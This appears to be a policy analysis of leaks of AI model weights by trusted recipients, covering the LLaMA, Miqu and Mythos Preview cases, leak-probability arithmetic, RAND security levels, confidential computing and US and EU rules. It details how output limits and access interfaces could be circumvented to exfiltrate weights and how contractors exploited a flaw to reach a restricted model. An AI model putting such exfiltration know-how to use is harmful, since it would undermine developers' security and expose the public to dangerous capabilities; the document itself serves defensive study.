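The LLaMA leak gained only a few months. By early June 2023, a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better than LLaMA. He concluded that it "wouldn't have made much difference" to progress whether LLaMA had come out. The gain was about three months if counted to Falcon's release, or four and a half months (137 days) if counted to Llama 2's.

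Miqu's users gained even less time, because Meta published a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in April 2024, less than three months after the leak. The SDXL 0.9, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 leaks each came less than four weeks before an official release.

Manning's argument weakens the case for benefit as much as the case for harm. Someone who says the leak was harmless because Falcon was coming anyway can't also credit the leak with bringing strong models to the public, since people could have started building on Falcon a few months later.

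The estimate of a few months could be too low, though. It assumes that Meta would have opened Llama 2 in July 2023 regardless, and if the leak influenced that decision, the leak gave people access earlier by more than a few months. The leak may also have had lasting effects through the software people wrote in those months, since hobbyists already had programs for shrinking and running similar models when Llama 2 arrived. But Gerganov had written whisper.cpp before the leak, and it did much the same for a speech recognition model, so he might well have written a similar program for the next good language model anyway.

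On this evidence, LLaMA's leak was a modest net benefit. Many people demonstrably used the extra months to learn and build things, while most of the predicted harm either didn't happen or went unnoticed. The main reason to doubt this conclusion is the possibility of unnoticed harm. Miqu's leak was a smaller net benefit because its users already had Llama 2 and Mixtral.

### Why a stronger model could be different

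LLaMA was well behind the best closed models when it leaked, and a person could do most of what a criminal might use it for, such as writing a plausible letter, almost as well. Casper and colleagues note that developers of closed models now report that their models are approaching critical risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developers consider stronger protection necessary. A model that gives real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon could do far more damage per user than LLaMA.

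The time gained might also be longer. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best models with public weights trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If a leading closed model leaked, everyone would get its abilities about that much sooner, assuming somebody would eventually have published a comparable model. Without a leak, defenders can use those months to fix software or prepare for a new kind of fraud.

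A developer that plans to publish a model can also prepare it, for instance by leaving texts on dangerous subjects out of the training data. A user who removes the model's refusals then has less dangerous knowledge to recover. Casper and colleagues report that leaving out such texts has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. A developer that expects to keep a model on its own computers can rely more on filters outside the model, which a leaked file doesn't include.

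Rare disasters also make past leaks a poor guide. Suppose public access to a model brings 10 units of benefit and 1 unit of harm each month, matching Presser's ratio. Releasing it four and a half months early then gains 9 × 4.5 = 40.5 units. Now suppose a stronger model brings the same monthly benefit and harm, but also has a 1% chance each month of enabling an attack that does 5,000 units of harm. That adds an expected 50 units of harm a month, so the same early release loses 41 × 4.5 = 184.5 units on average. Yet there would be about a 96% chance of no attack during those months, in which case the leak would look as harmless as LLaMA's.

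The benefits of a leak have probably shrunk too. In early 2023 a hobbyist or unfunded researcher had few good alternatives to the leaked LLaMA. Today they can legally download much stronger models. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which has let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones.

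## How can developers share weights with fewer leaks?

Developers can prevent most leaks by trusted recipients if they let people use a model without giving them a file they can copy. When research needs the weights themselves, the safest course is to share them with few people, and to publish them soon if the model is safe to publish. Vetting, contracts and credit for early users probably also help, but nobody has measured how much.

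### The chance of at least one leak

If n people hold the weights and each has a chance p of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one person keeps the file private, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that everyone does. If p is 0.1% and 40 people have the file, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. But if the 40 recipients are organizations, and 25 people in each can open the file, n is 1,000 and the chance is about 63%. A developer that counted organizations instead of people would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 16.

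The 0.1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured p. The known leaks are little help, since private sharing stays hidden and developers rarely say how many people had a model. The answer depends heavily on the guess:

| Chance that each person leaks | 40 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 63% |
| 1% | 33% | Over 99.9% |

The formula also works only if people decide independently, which colleagues often don't. If all 25 people at a firm would make the same choice, the firm behaves like one person, and the true chance of a leak is closer to 4% than to 63%. A delayed release could also annoy every recipient and raise p for all of them. The chance of a leak also grows with time. If p is 0.1% per month, 40 people who keep the file for a year have a 38% chance of at least one leak.

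When the risk is small, it is roughly n × p, so halving either number halves it. A developer can count n but can only guess at p and at what would lower it, which is a good reason to start by reducing the number of people who have a usable file.

### Access without the file

A person who never receives the weights can't leak them. Companies that sell access to their best models mostly rely on withholding the weights. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared its unreleased and proprietary weights only with its partner Microsoft, and gave everyone else access through an API. People can still leak hosted access, as artists did when they opened Sora to the public, but OpenAI ended that access within hours.

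The burden falls mainly on researchers who study how a model works inside, who want to read its internal calculations and change some of the weights to see what happens. RAND notes that popular software for this kind of research and for debugging requires full access to the weights.

A developer can give researchers more than chat access while keeping the weights on its own server. RAND suggests two functions that trusted researchers could use to fine-tune a model toward a goal. One takes the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other works backward and returns gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would change the result.

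Such functions need careful design. Even if a function returns only a single weight, a short program could call it billions of times and collect the whole model. RAND also warns against letting researchers run the model with any scoring formula they like, because an engineer could choose formulas whose results reveal the weights.

The European Union now expects developers to give some outsiders this richer access. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), independent evaluators should get a model's internal activations and gradients where appropriate, as well as the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Developers can provide access through an API, on the evaluator's premises or on hardware the developer supplies.

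### Secure research environments

In a secure research environment, researchers run their own code on the weights, but the developer controls what they can take away. RAND includes this arrangement in the third of its five security levels, which range from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The third level is the first meant to stop insiders. RAND's examples of these insiders are disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It does not list enthusiasts, although it cites the LLaMA and Miqu leaks.

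One version is a server that accepts any amount of code and data but sends little back. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, at which copying a one-terabyte (1,000 GB) model would take about 285 years. RAND also considers a monthly allowance of 1 GB per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. One researcher would then need about 83 years to copy the model, and all 50 together would need 20 months.

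These figures overstate the protection, because a thief doesn't need every bit. If the terabyte holds 16-bit weights, a 4-bit copy would be 250 GB, and the 50 researchers could remove it in five months. In some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file.

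Output limits protect small models much less. With the same allowance of 1 GB a month, one person could copy the 4-bit version of Miqu in about three and a half years and the smallest LLaMA, also at 4 bits, in four months. RAND acknowledges that such limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

RAND's other version is an isolated room. Engineers can do anything they like with the weights there, but the computers have no network connection or working USB ports, and guards stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. This suits research that needs the weights themselves, since researchers can remember their findings when they leave but can't memorize 70 billion numbers. However, the room is expensive, hard to provide for many people, and inconvenient for researchers who live far away.

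The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limiting output. Some thought it was extremely useful and not very burdensome, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. They agreed more that weights are easier to protect because a developer can keep them in a few places. RAND points out in a later report that research ideas are harder to protect because people can pass them on in conversation.

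Moving to a secure environment also doesn't remove the copies people already have. Most researchers could download UK Biobank's data until 2024, and public uploads of the data still increased in 2025, perhaps partly because people had kept their old files.

### Confidential computing

Some customers want to run a model on their own machines to keep their data in-house. Confidential computing could let them do this without being able to read the weights. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. A delivery could work like this:

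1. The protected area on the customer's processor creates a pair of matching keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock data, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key never leaves the protected area.
2. The processor sends the developer a signed report, which shows that the hardware is genuine and identifies the program loaded in the protected area.
3. The developer checks the report, locks the weights for that particular processor and sends the locked file.
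4. The customer stores the file like any other. An employee can copy it, but the copy is useless on another machine.
5. When someone asks the model a question, the approved program unlocks the weights inside the protected area, calculates the answer and sends out only the answer.

If Mistral had delivered Miqu this way, the over-enthusiastic employee could have uploaded only a file that nobody else could run.

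The software matters as much as the hardware. RAND says the protected area should run only code that the developer has specified, audited and signed, and that this code must be unable to output the weights or the key. A careless debugging feature could expose either one.

RAND found overwhelming agreement among experts that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. But it also wrote in 2024 that the technology was not ready for production use on the processors that run AI models, and that the available versions didn't protect against physical attacks. This is a serious gap when the customer keeps the machine in its own building. The gap matters more for stopping spies than enthusiasts, though, since someone who wants to share a model with friends is unlikely to take a processor apart.

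Confidential computing limits what customers can do with a model. They can't fine-tune it or examine its internal calculations unless the approved program allows it, and the developer must audit more code for every new kind of experiment. Confidential computing is therefore a better fit for a bank using a model than for a laboratory studying one.

Casper and colleagues discuss some other ways to give people part of a model or a restricted copy:

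- **Split deployment.** The customer runs some of the model's layers and the developer runs the rest. The two computers have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. If the developer holds back only a small part, an attacker may be able to reconstruct it.
- **Hardware locking.** The model runs only on particular secure hardware. Many smaller developers and users could not afford this.
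- **Homomorphic encryption.** The customer's computer calculates with encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Miqu has about a thousand times as many.

### Fewer people with the weights

Where people need the weights, the most dependable way to reduce leaks is to give fewer people access. RAND's third security level would let at most 100 people run their own code through an interface with limited output, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking, the formula would put the chance of at least one leak at about 10%, 5% and 2% for these groups. The real chances should be lower for the two larger groups, because the restrictions make copying difficult.

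RAND wrote these limits for a developer's own staff. At the same level, it would allow no outside service to access the weights, and at the next level it would ban access by any third party. Meta could not have run its gated release of LLaMA under those rules. But RAND leaves out models whose weights are not critical to secure, and a developer might reasonably put a modest research model in that category.

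RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND proposes moving most people to restricted interfaces so that fewer need direct access.

A developer that shares weights with other organizations can ask each one to name the people who will hold the file. If each of the 40 organizations in the example names two people instead of giving access to 25, n falls from 1,000 to 80 and the chance of a leak from 63% to about 8%. The developer also has to know where the copies are. The EU code calls for an internal register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies the weights to a device outside the developer's control, and a check at least every six months of who still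 needs access.

Requiring two people to take part in making any copy would reduce the risk further. RAND says that several people, including a senior executive, should approve every full copy. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of being willing to leak the weights, the chance that both people in a given pair are willing is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Close colleagues' decisions are not fully independent, but an impulsive person would still have to explain the idea to someone else first.

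Shorter lists probably exclude students, independent researchers and people in poorer countries most often, because they are harder to check than professors at well-known universities. Refusals can also create demand for a leak, as they did with LLaMA, and an excluded researcher might ask a colleague who has the weights for a copy as a favor. A developer can limit these problems by offering hosted access widely and sharing the weights only with projects that need them.

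### Vetting, responsibility and terms

Some people are more likely to leak than others, so vetting could be very effective if it identified those most likely to leak. Suppose 990 of 1,000 recipients would never leak, while the other ten each have a 10% chance of leaking. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one leak is 65%. Removing five of those ten would cut that chance to 41%, about as much as removing 500 recipients at random.

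Background checks are poor at finding enthusiasts. They can reveal a criminal record, heavy debts or false credentials, but an eager researcher may have none of these. Jack Teixeira had passed the checks for a top-secret clearance before he leaked classified documents. Vetting would help most against applicants who lie about who they are, as the LLaMA leaker may have done.

Colleagues may notice warning signs that a background check would miss. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of removing information. In almost 40% of the cases, other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. RAND recommends training staff to report such behavior and conducting extensive screening every six months of anyone with access to the weights. But noticing a problem only helps if someone acts on it. Teixeira's superiors warned him twice but did not remove his access.

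RAND also recommends telling employees about the consequences of a leak and that the developer monitors how they use the weights. It says that having them sign a statement appears to increase awareness and compliance. Telling recipients about recipient marks serves the same purpose. But expected punishment made no significant difference in the workplace survey by Guo and colleagues, which is a reason not to expect too much from threats.

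The same survey found that people cared whether their coworkers approved. Developers could therefore make one respected person in each group responsible for the file, so that a leak would embarrass someone the others know. That person could keep the only copy, record who uses it and answer questions about what the license allows. This would require few resources, but no developer seems to have tested it.

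Clear license terms can head off excuses for leaking. A license could state in a few plain sentences that giving the file to a colleague counts as a leak, even the day before an official release. It should also explain how to get that colleague approved. Someone who leaks for convenience is probably more likely to read four sentences next to the download button than page 12 of an agreement.

### Measures aimed at the motive

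Enthusiasts want to use a model, talk about it and get credit for it, and a developer can give them much of this without a leak. The evidence for this approach is thin. It comes from what leakers seem to have wanted, and no one appears to have published a comparison of leak rates with and without these measures.

**Short embargoes.** Recipients may find it easier to keep a secret for two weeks than for an unlimited time. If 1,000 people each have a 0.01% chance of leaking per week, the chance of at least one leak is 18% over two weeks and 93% over six months. The weekly chance probably rises near the end of an embargo, when most of the leaks that may have come from enthusiasts happened, but a leak that late gives people little extra time with the model.

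A short embargo leaves less time to find problems. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. A developer could give 20 evaluators the weights for those four weeks, then share them with the other 1,000 people one week before release. With the same weekly chance of a leak per person, the risk would be about 10%, compared with 40% if all 1,020 people had the weights for five weeks.

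**Early credit.** Someone who leaks for status wants to show that they had the model first. A developer could let testers publish examples of the model's output before announcing it, then name the testers in the announcement. This takes almost no effort, but other people could use the public list to find someone to ask for a copy or to hack. Credit would not satisfy someone who enjoys being the only source of the file.

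Developers can give recipients a lawful way to share results, since researchers need to publish and people who argue about a model online want evidence. Under the EU code, a developer can't use its disclosure rules to delay or block an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases. It also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These protections cover findings, not weights, but they remove one reason to go around the developer.

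Developers can also make approved sharing more convenient. A recipient who can add a colleague through a short form and get an answer the same day has less reason to send the file privately. Each addition increases n, but the developer knows who was added. Developers could also offer a tool that packages a project's code for a journal and leaves out the restricted files, which could help prevent accidental uploads like those of UK Biobank data.

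**Prompt open release.** Once anyone can download a model, nobody has a reason to leak it. Stability AI accepted every applicant for SDXL 0.9 within days of the leak, and could have done so earlier. Prompt release is also best for research, because everyone gets the weights.

Publishing the weights is the wrong choice for a model that could do serious damage, because the developer can't reverse it. Before publishing, a developer should test what the model can do once its refusals are removed. Casper and colleagues say that removing them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models built to resist it. Yet they knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

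### What the rules require

Recent rules in Europe, California and New York address weight security, but only for the most powerful models, and none deals specifically with enthusiasts.

| Rule | Duties concerning insiders | When a developer must report a leak |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Limit direct access, check backgrounds, train staff, track copies | Within 5 days, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
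| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights | Within 15 days, if it results in death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar plan | Within 72 hours, if it results in death or injury |

The EU code is the most detailed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that companies may show compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission can begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect.

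Companies that sign the code promise to protect their models against theft and "unauthorised releases", and the second term fits leaks by well-meaning recipients. They must name insiders among the threats they plan for. Besides the register and alerts, they agree to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights, and to test staff integrity periodically. The code also lists RAND's study as relevant guidance.

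The security duties end when the developer publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. A model like LLaMA or Miqu would be exempt today, which is sensible because leaking it would add little to what the public has.

The five-day deadline covers a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "exfiltration" (unauthorized removal) of weights. The code doesn't say whether a file upload by an approved customer's employee counts. A cautious developer would report it, since the effect on the public is the same.

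The security duty in California's SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer "by internal or external parties". The law lets them choose the measures, but they must publish a plan and follow it.

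A leak counts as a reportable incident under SB 53 only if it results in death or bodily injury, or leads to a catastrophe that the law covers separately. LLaMA's leak would not have qualified. The model also fell far below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, its largest version took about 5 × 10²³ (6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion), roughly half a percent of the threshold.

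New York first wrote a broader rule. The original RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it, counted the theft, "inadvertent release" or escape of weights as a safety incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. "Inadvertent" describes an accident better than a deliberate upload, but the same list included misappropriation and unauthorized access, which could have covered an enthusiast who uploaded weights on purpose.

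The amended version drops this wording. In the New York State Senate's text, unauthorized access to or removal of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, as in California. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the governor signed the changes on March 27, 2026, to bring the law closer to California's. Fines for failing to report start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations.

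The change makes the reporting rule much less useful for leaks. Under this provision, a developer that lost the weights of a dangerous model would have no duty to tell the state until someone was hurt. By then the file could have been public for months, and the state would have lost the time it needed to warn hospitals or help companies fix their software.

The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* as of October 2026. DWT warns that the federal government may challenge both states' laws. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would set minimum standards for developers' plans, which the current law mostly leaves to the companies.

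## Could today's strongest models leak this way?

An outside researcher or customer is now unlikely to leak one of the strongest models, because developers rarely give outsiders the weights. Those who still could are mainly the developer's own staff, the companies that host its models, and a few customers and government sites that run a model on their own machines. They could copy the weights in hours. In April 2026 a private group of enthusiasts gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, but they used it on hosted computers, and nothing suggests they took any weights.

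### Who can reach the weights

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard called ASL-3. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* lists some of the more than 100 controls involved. One requires two people to authorize access to the weights, and another allows computers to run only approved software. The company aimed these measures mainly at capable attackers who don't work for a government, and acknowledged in its accompanying report that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

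The standard required less protection against people who already had access. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definitions in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic committed to guarding against "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to the systems that process model weights. The policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who had that access or could request it for a limited time. The employee who leaked Miqu would count as sophisticated by this definition, even if he or she only uploaded three files.

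Anthropic's two-person rule still restricted these insiders, so "out of scope" meant only that the company did not promise to stop them. Anthropic has since changed the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the 2026 version requires protection against insider threats. According to Mowshowitz, that version also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

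Cloud companies are the main outside holders of model weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to models that other companies developed, and the weights have to be on a server's processors while the model runs. If some of a cloud company's engineers can reach the weights, they are authorized recipients in the same sense as the staff of Mistral's customer. But their employer earns money from keeping the model private and probably has much better security than a typical early-access customer.

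A few organizations run leading models on their own premises. Since 2025 Google has offered a version of Gemini that customers can run in their own data centers, including ones with no internet connection. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. These arrangements are the closest modern equivalent to the Miqu delivery. Whether an employee could leak a usable file depends on protections such as confidential computing.

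Military networks may become another such place. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to provide models for classified networks. A classified network is separate from the public internet, so a copy of the weights presumably has to be on machines inside it. It is unclear whether OpenAI, a cloud company or the government would run those machines.

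Far more people can use a developer's models than can copy them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people reached Anthropic's models through the systems the company uses to collect human feedback. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the logging of flagged messages. This was a serious lapse, but it gave none of the 50,000 people a copy of the weights to leak. If Anthropic had given them all copies, a leak would have been almost certain.

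### What size prevents

The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so this example assumes one trillion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the file would be 1 trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). Copying it at the 40 MB per second that Presser measured for his copy of LLaMA would take 25,000 seconds, or just under seven hours.

The table below also uses the two other speeds he measured, 11 MB per second for the torrent and 200 MB per second for Meta's server. The last column gives the number of 80 GB processors needed just to hold the weights.

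| Bits per weight | File size | At 11 MB/s | At 40 MB/s | At 200 MB/s | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 51 hours | 14 hours | 2.8 hours | 25 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 25 hours | 7 hours | 1.4 hours | 13 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 13 hours | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 7 |

A model's size does little to stop someone who can copy its weights freely. A terabyte fits on a portable drive and is only about four times the size of the LLaMA torrent. People have already shared nearly that much data in the Llama 3.1 405B torrent, which was about 820 GB.

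Size is a bigger obstacle for the people who download the file. Thirteen data-center processors cost far more than a hobbyist can usually spend, and they need special servers to work together. Renting is easier, since thirteen processors would cost $26 an hour at the $2 rate Presser quoted for one in 2023, and a group could split the bill. A 4-bit copy would fit on a single server with eight processors and leave 140 GB for the model's working memory. A company willing to ignore the developer could also host the model and sell access to it, as Featherless AI still did with a rebuilt Miqu in 2026.

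Users would also need a program that supports the model's architecture. Meta had published LLaMA's program, and Miqu came in a format that llama.cpp could already run. A closed model may have an unusual design that no public program supports. Skilled people might need days or weeks to write one, but that probably wouldn't stop them.

A large file is harder to remove unnoticed. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights, a measure it calls preliminary. But the limit can't apply to everyone all the time, because the company has to copy the weights to new servers to run the model for customers. Anyone who can approve those transfers can get around the limit, which is one reason to require a second person's approval.

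On an isolated network, a model's size may be its best protection. Jack Teixeira leaked secrets as typed text and images, but nobody could get a terabyte of weights out that way. A person in his position would have to connect a storage device or find a link to another network, and either would be easier to detect than taking a photograph.

### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because of its ability to attack computer systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and written working programs to exploit some of them. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws first, so it gave access to the partners in a program called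 Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to around 40 more organizations.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The report relied on documents and one member of the group, who stayed anonymous for fear of reprisal. The member also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the group had access.

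The group met in a Discord channel for people who hunt for information about unreleased models. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the member worked for a contractor and had permission to use some Anthropic models to evaluate them. The group used this access and what it had learned about Anthropic's systems to work out where to find Mythos. The member said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

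The member told Bloomberg that the group was interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". It had given Mythos tasks such as building simple websites and had avoided any that involved cybersecurity.

This is the closest that anyone who misused legitimate access to a leading model has come to saying they did it out of enthusiasm. The statement is also self-serving. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* made that point by joking that the public had to take the group at its word. The member said the group chose harmless tasks partly to avoid detection by Anthropic, and a criminal testing the access would have had the same reason to start with websites. The tasks are therefore weaker evidence of good intent than they seem.

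The decision to talk to Bloomberg is better evidence. Someone who planned to use the model for attacks, or to sell access, would not have wanted Anthropic to find out. The member gave a reporter a live demonstration, which almost guaranteed that the group would lose access to the model. That makes sense for someone who wanted recognition for getting in, and perhaps enjoyed that as much as using the model.

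Heath Renfrow, a co-founder of the security company Fenix24, told Information Security Buzz that the group's lack of malice was irrelevant because any unauthorized access means a loss of control. He is right that Anthropic couldn't rely on the group's good intentions. But motive affects what is likely to happen next, and a group that wanted to attack hospitals could have done a lot of damage in two weeks.

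### What Anthropic found

Anthropic first said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems. It said it had found no evidence that the access went beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's core systems.

Anthropic published a fuller account in its Risk Report on August 14. According to The Next Web's summary, the company received an outside tip in April. It then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors, which supply people to rate and correct a model's answers, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to run models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them.

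The summary very probably describes the same incident, since the month, the model, the contractors and the two weeks all match, though it doesn't mention the Discord group. Bloomberg's source described one contractor's employee and a group of friends, while Anthropic found that several contractors were involved. The group may have included more than one of them, or other contractors may have used the same flaw separately.

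Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks. Anthropic has an interest in a reassuring finding, but this one is technically plausible, since an API key doesn't give access to the weights. The report also disclosed a good deal that embarrassed the company. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose, though he added that this assumes it left out nothing worse.

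However, the copy of Mythos Preview that the contractors reached was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons, so it was more dangerous than the version most of Anthropic's approved partners presumably had. Anthropic also needed a tip to discover the access, which by its own account had gone unnoticed for about two weeks. In April, John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo had told Information Security Buzz that it would be odd for such access to go unnoticed, because Anthropic should have been monitoring a model like Mythos closely.

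The people involved resemble enthusiasts, but the incident falls outside the definition of an enthusiast leak because they had permission to use some models but not this one, and they got to use it without obtaining the file. If a contractor had received Mythos as a file, as Mistral's customer apparently received Miqu, Anthropic could have done nothing useful in those 90 minutes.

### Fewer holders, stronger temptation

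The Mythos case supports two views of the risk. The first is that hosting has largely closed the route by which LLaMA and Miqu leaked, since a determined group with an insider's help managed only to use the model before Anthropic shut it out. The second is that withholding a model makes it more exciting, which increases the reward for anyone who can leak it.

Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck made the second argument to Information Security Buzz. He said that Anthropic's message about Mythos was "effectively a challenge", and compared it to a contest in which hackers try to break into a system. The timing fits this, since the group gained access on the day of the announcement. But the Discord channel already existed to look for unreleased models, and its members had access to several that Anthropic had not advertised as dangerous, so they might have been just as pleased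 with an ordinary model that nobody else had.

The number of people with access matters as well as the temptation. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said that unauthorized access "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use Mythos (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). With that many people, even a small chance of each one sharing access can make a breach likely. For 2,000 people with a 0.1% chance each, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. However, the breach came through a vendor's worker, whom a count of the partner companies' employees would have missed.

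Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, since a "random Discord online forum" had managed it. There is no public evidence of this, but his reasoning is worth taking seriously because professional spies could have found the same flaw and would not have told the press.

For weights, having fewer holders probably lowers the risk more than the stronger temptation raises it. In the earlier example, 1,000 recipients with a 0.1% chance each made a leak about 63% likely. Now suppose the developer keeps the model to itself, only 20 employees can copy it, and the excitement makes each of them ten times as likely to leak. The chance of a leak is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Each employee would have to be about fifty times as likely to leak, a 5% chance, to match the risk from the 1,000 recipients.

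A lower chance of a leak doesn't necessarily mean less expected harm. In this example the chance falls by a factor of about 3.5, so expected harm would still rise if a leak did more than about 3.5 times as much damage. Leaking a model that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system could easily do far more than 3.5 times as much damage as leaking LLaMA, which mostly wrote passable text.

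### Models that stay inside the company

The public can't use today's strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her that the companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

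Anthropic had already described one such model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company's staff were heavily using a "Model 2" it had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains many exploratory versions for its own use. Each version has its own weights, so the company has more files to protect than its list of products suggests.

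If a developer keeps a model internal, customers and partners can't leak it, but staff and any cloud company whose machines run the model still can. Keeping it internal also lengthens the period in which a leak would give outsiders something they couldn't otherwise get. Most of the earlier leaks came shortly before an official release, but a developer may never plan to release an internal model.

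Employees' attitudes could reduce the risk. Staff at these companies do sometimes share confidential information, but those who spoke to Mills did so because they feared the models. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release is very unlikely to post it online for fun. The risk comes more from colleagues who think the fears are exaggerated. There are probably some, since Mills found disagreement about whether the problems can be fixed.

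An employee who only wants to use a powerful model also has little reason to take the file. Staff at Anthropic can already use Model 2 at work, on computers much better than their own. They would lose that access, and probably a very well-paid job, if the company traced a leak to them. An employee could still want to impress outsiders, but can partly do that by hinting at what the model can do.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. A company that restricts a model to internal use still has to decide whether to give outside evaluators access. Members of the Mythos group said they could reach several unreleased Anthropic models through a contractor hired to evaluate them.
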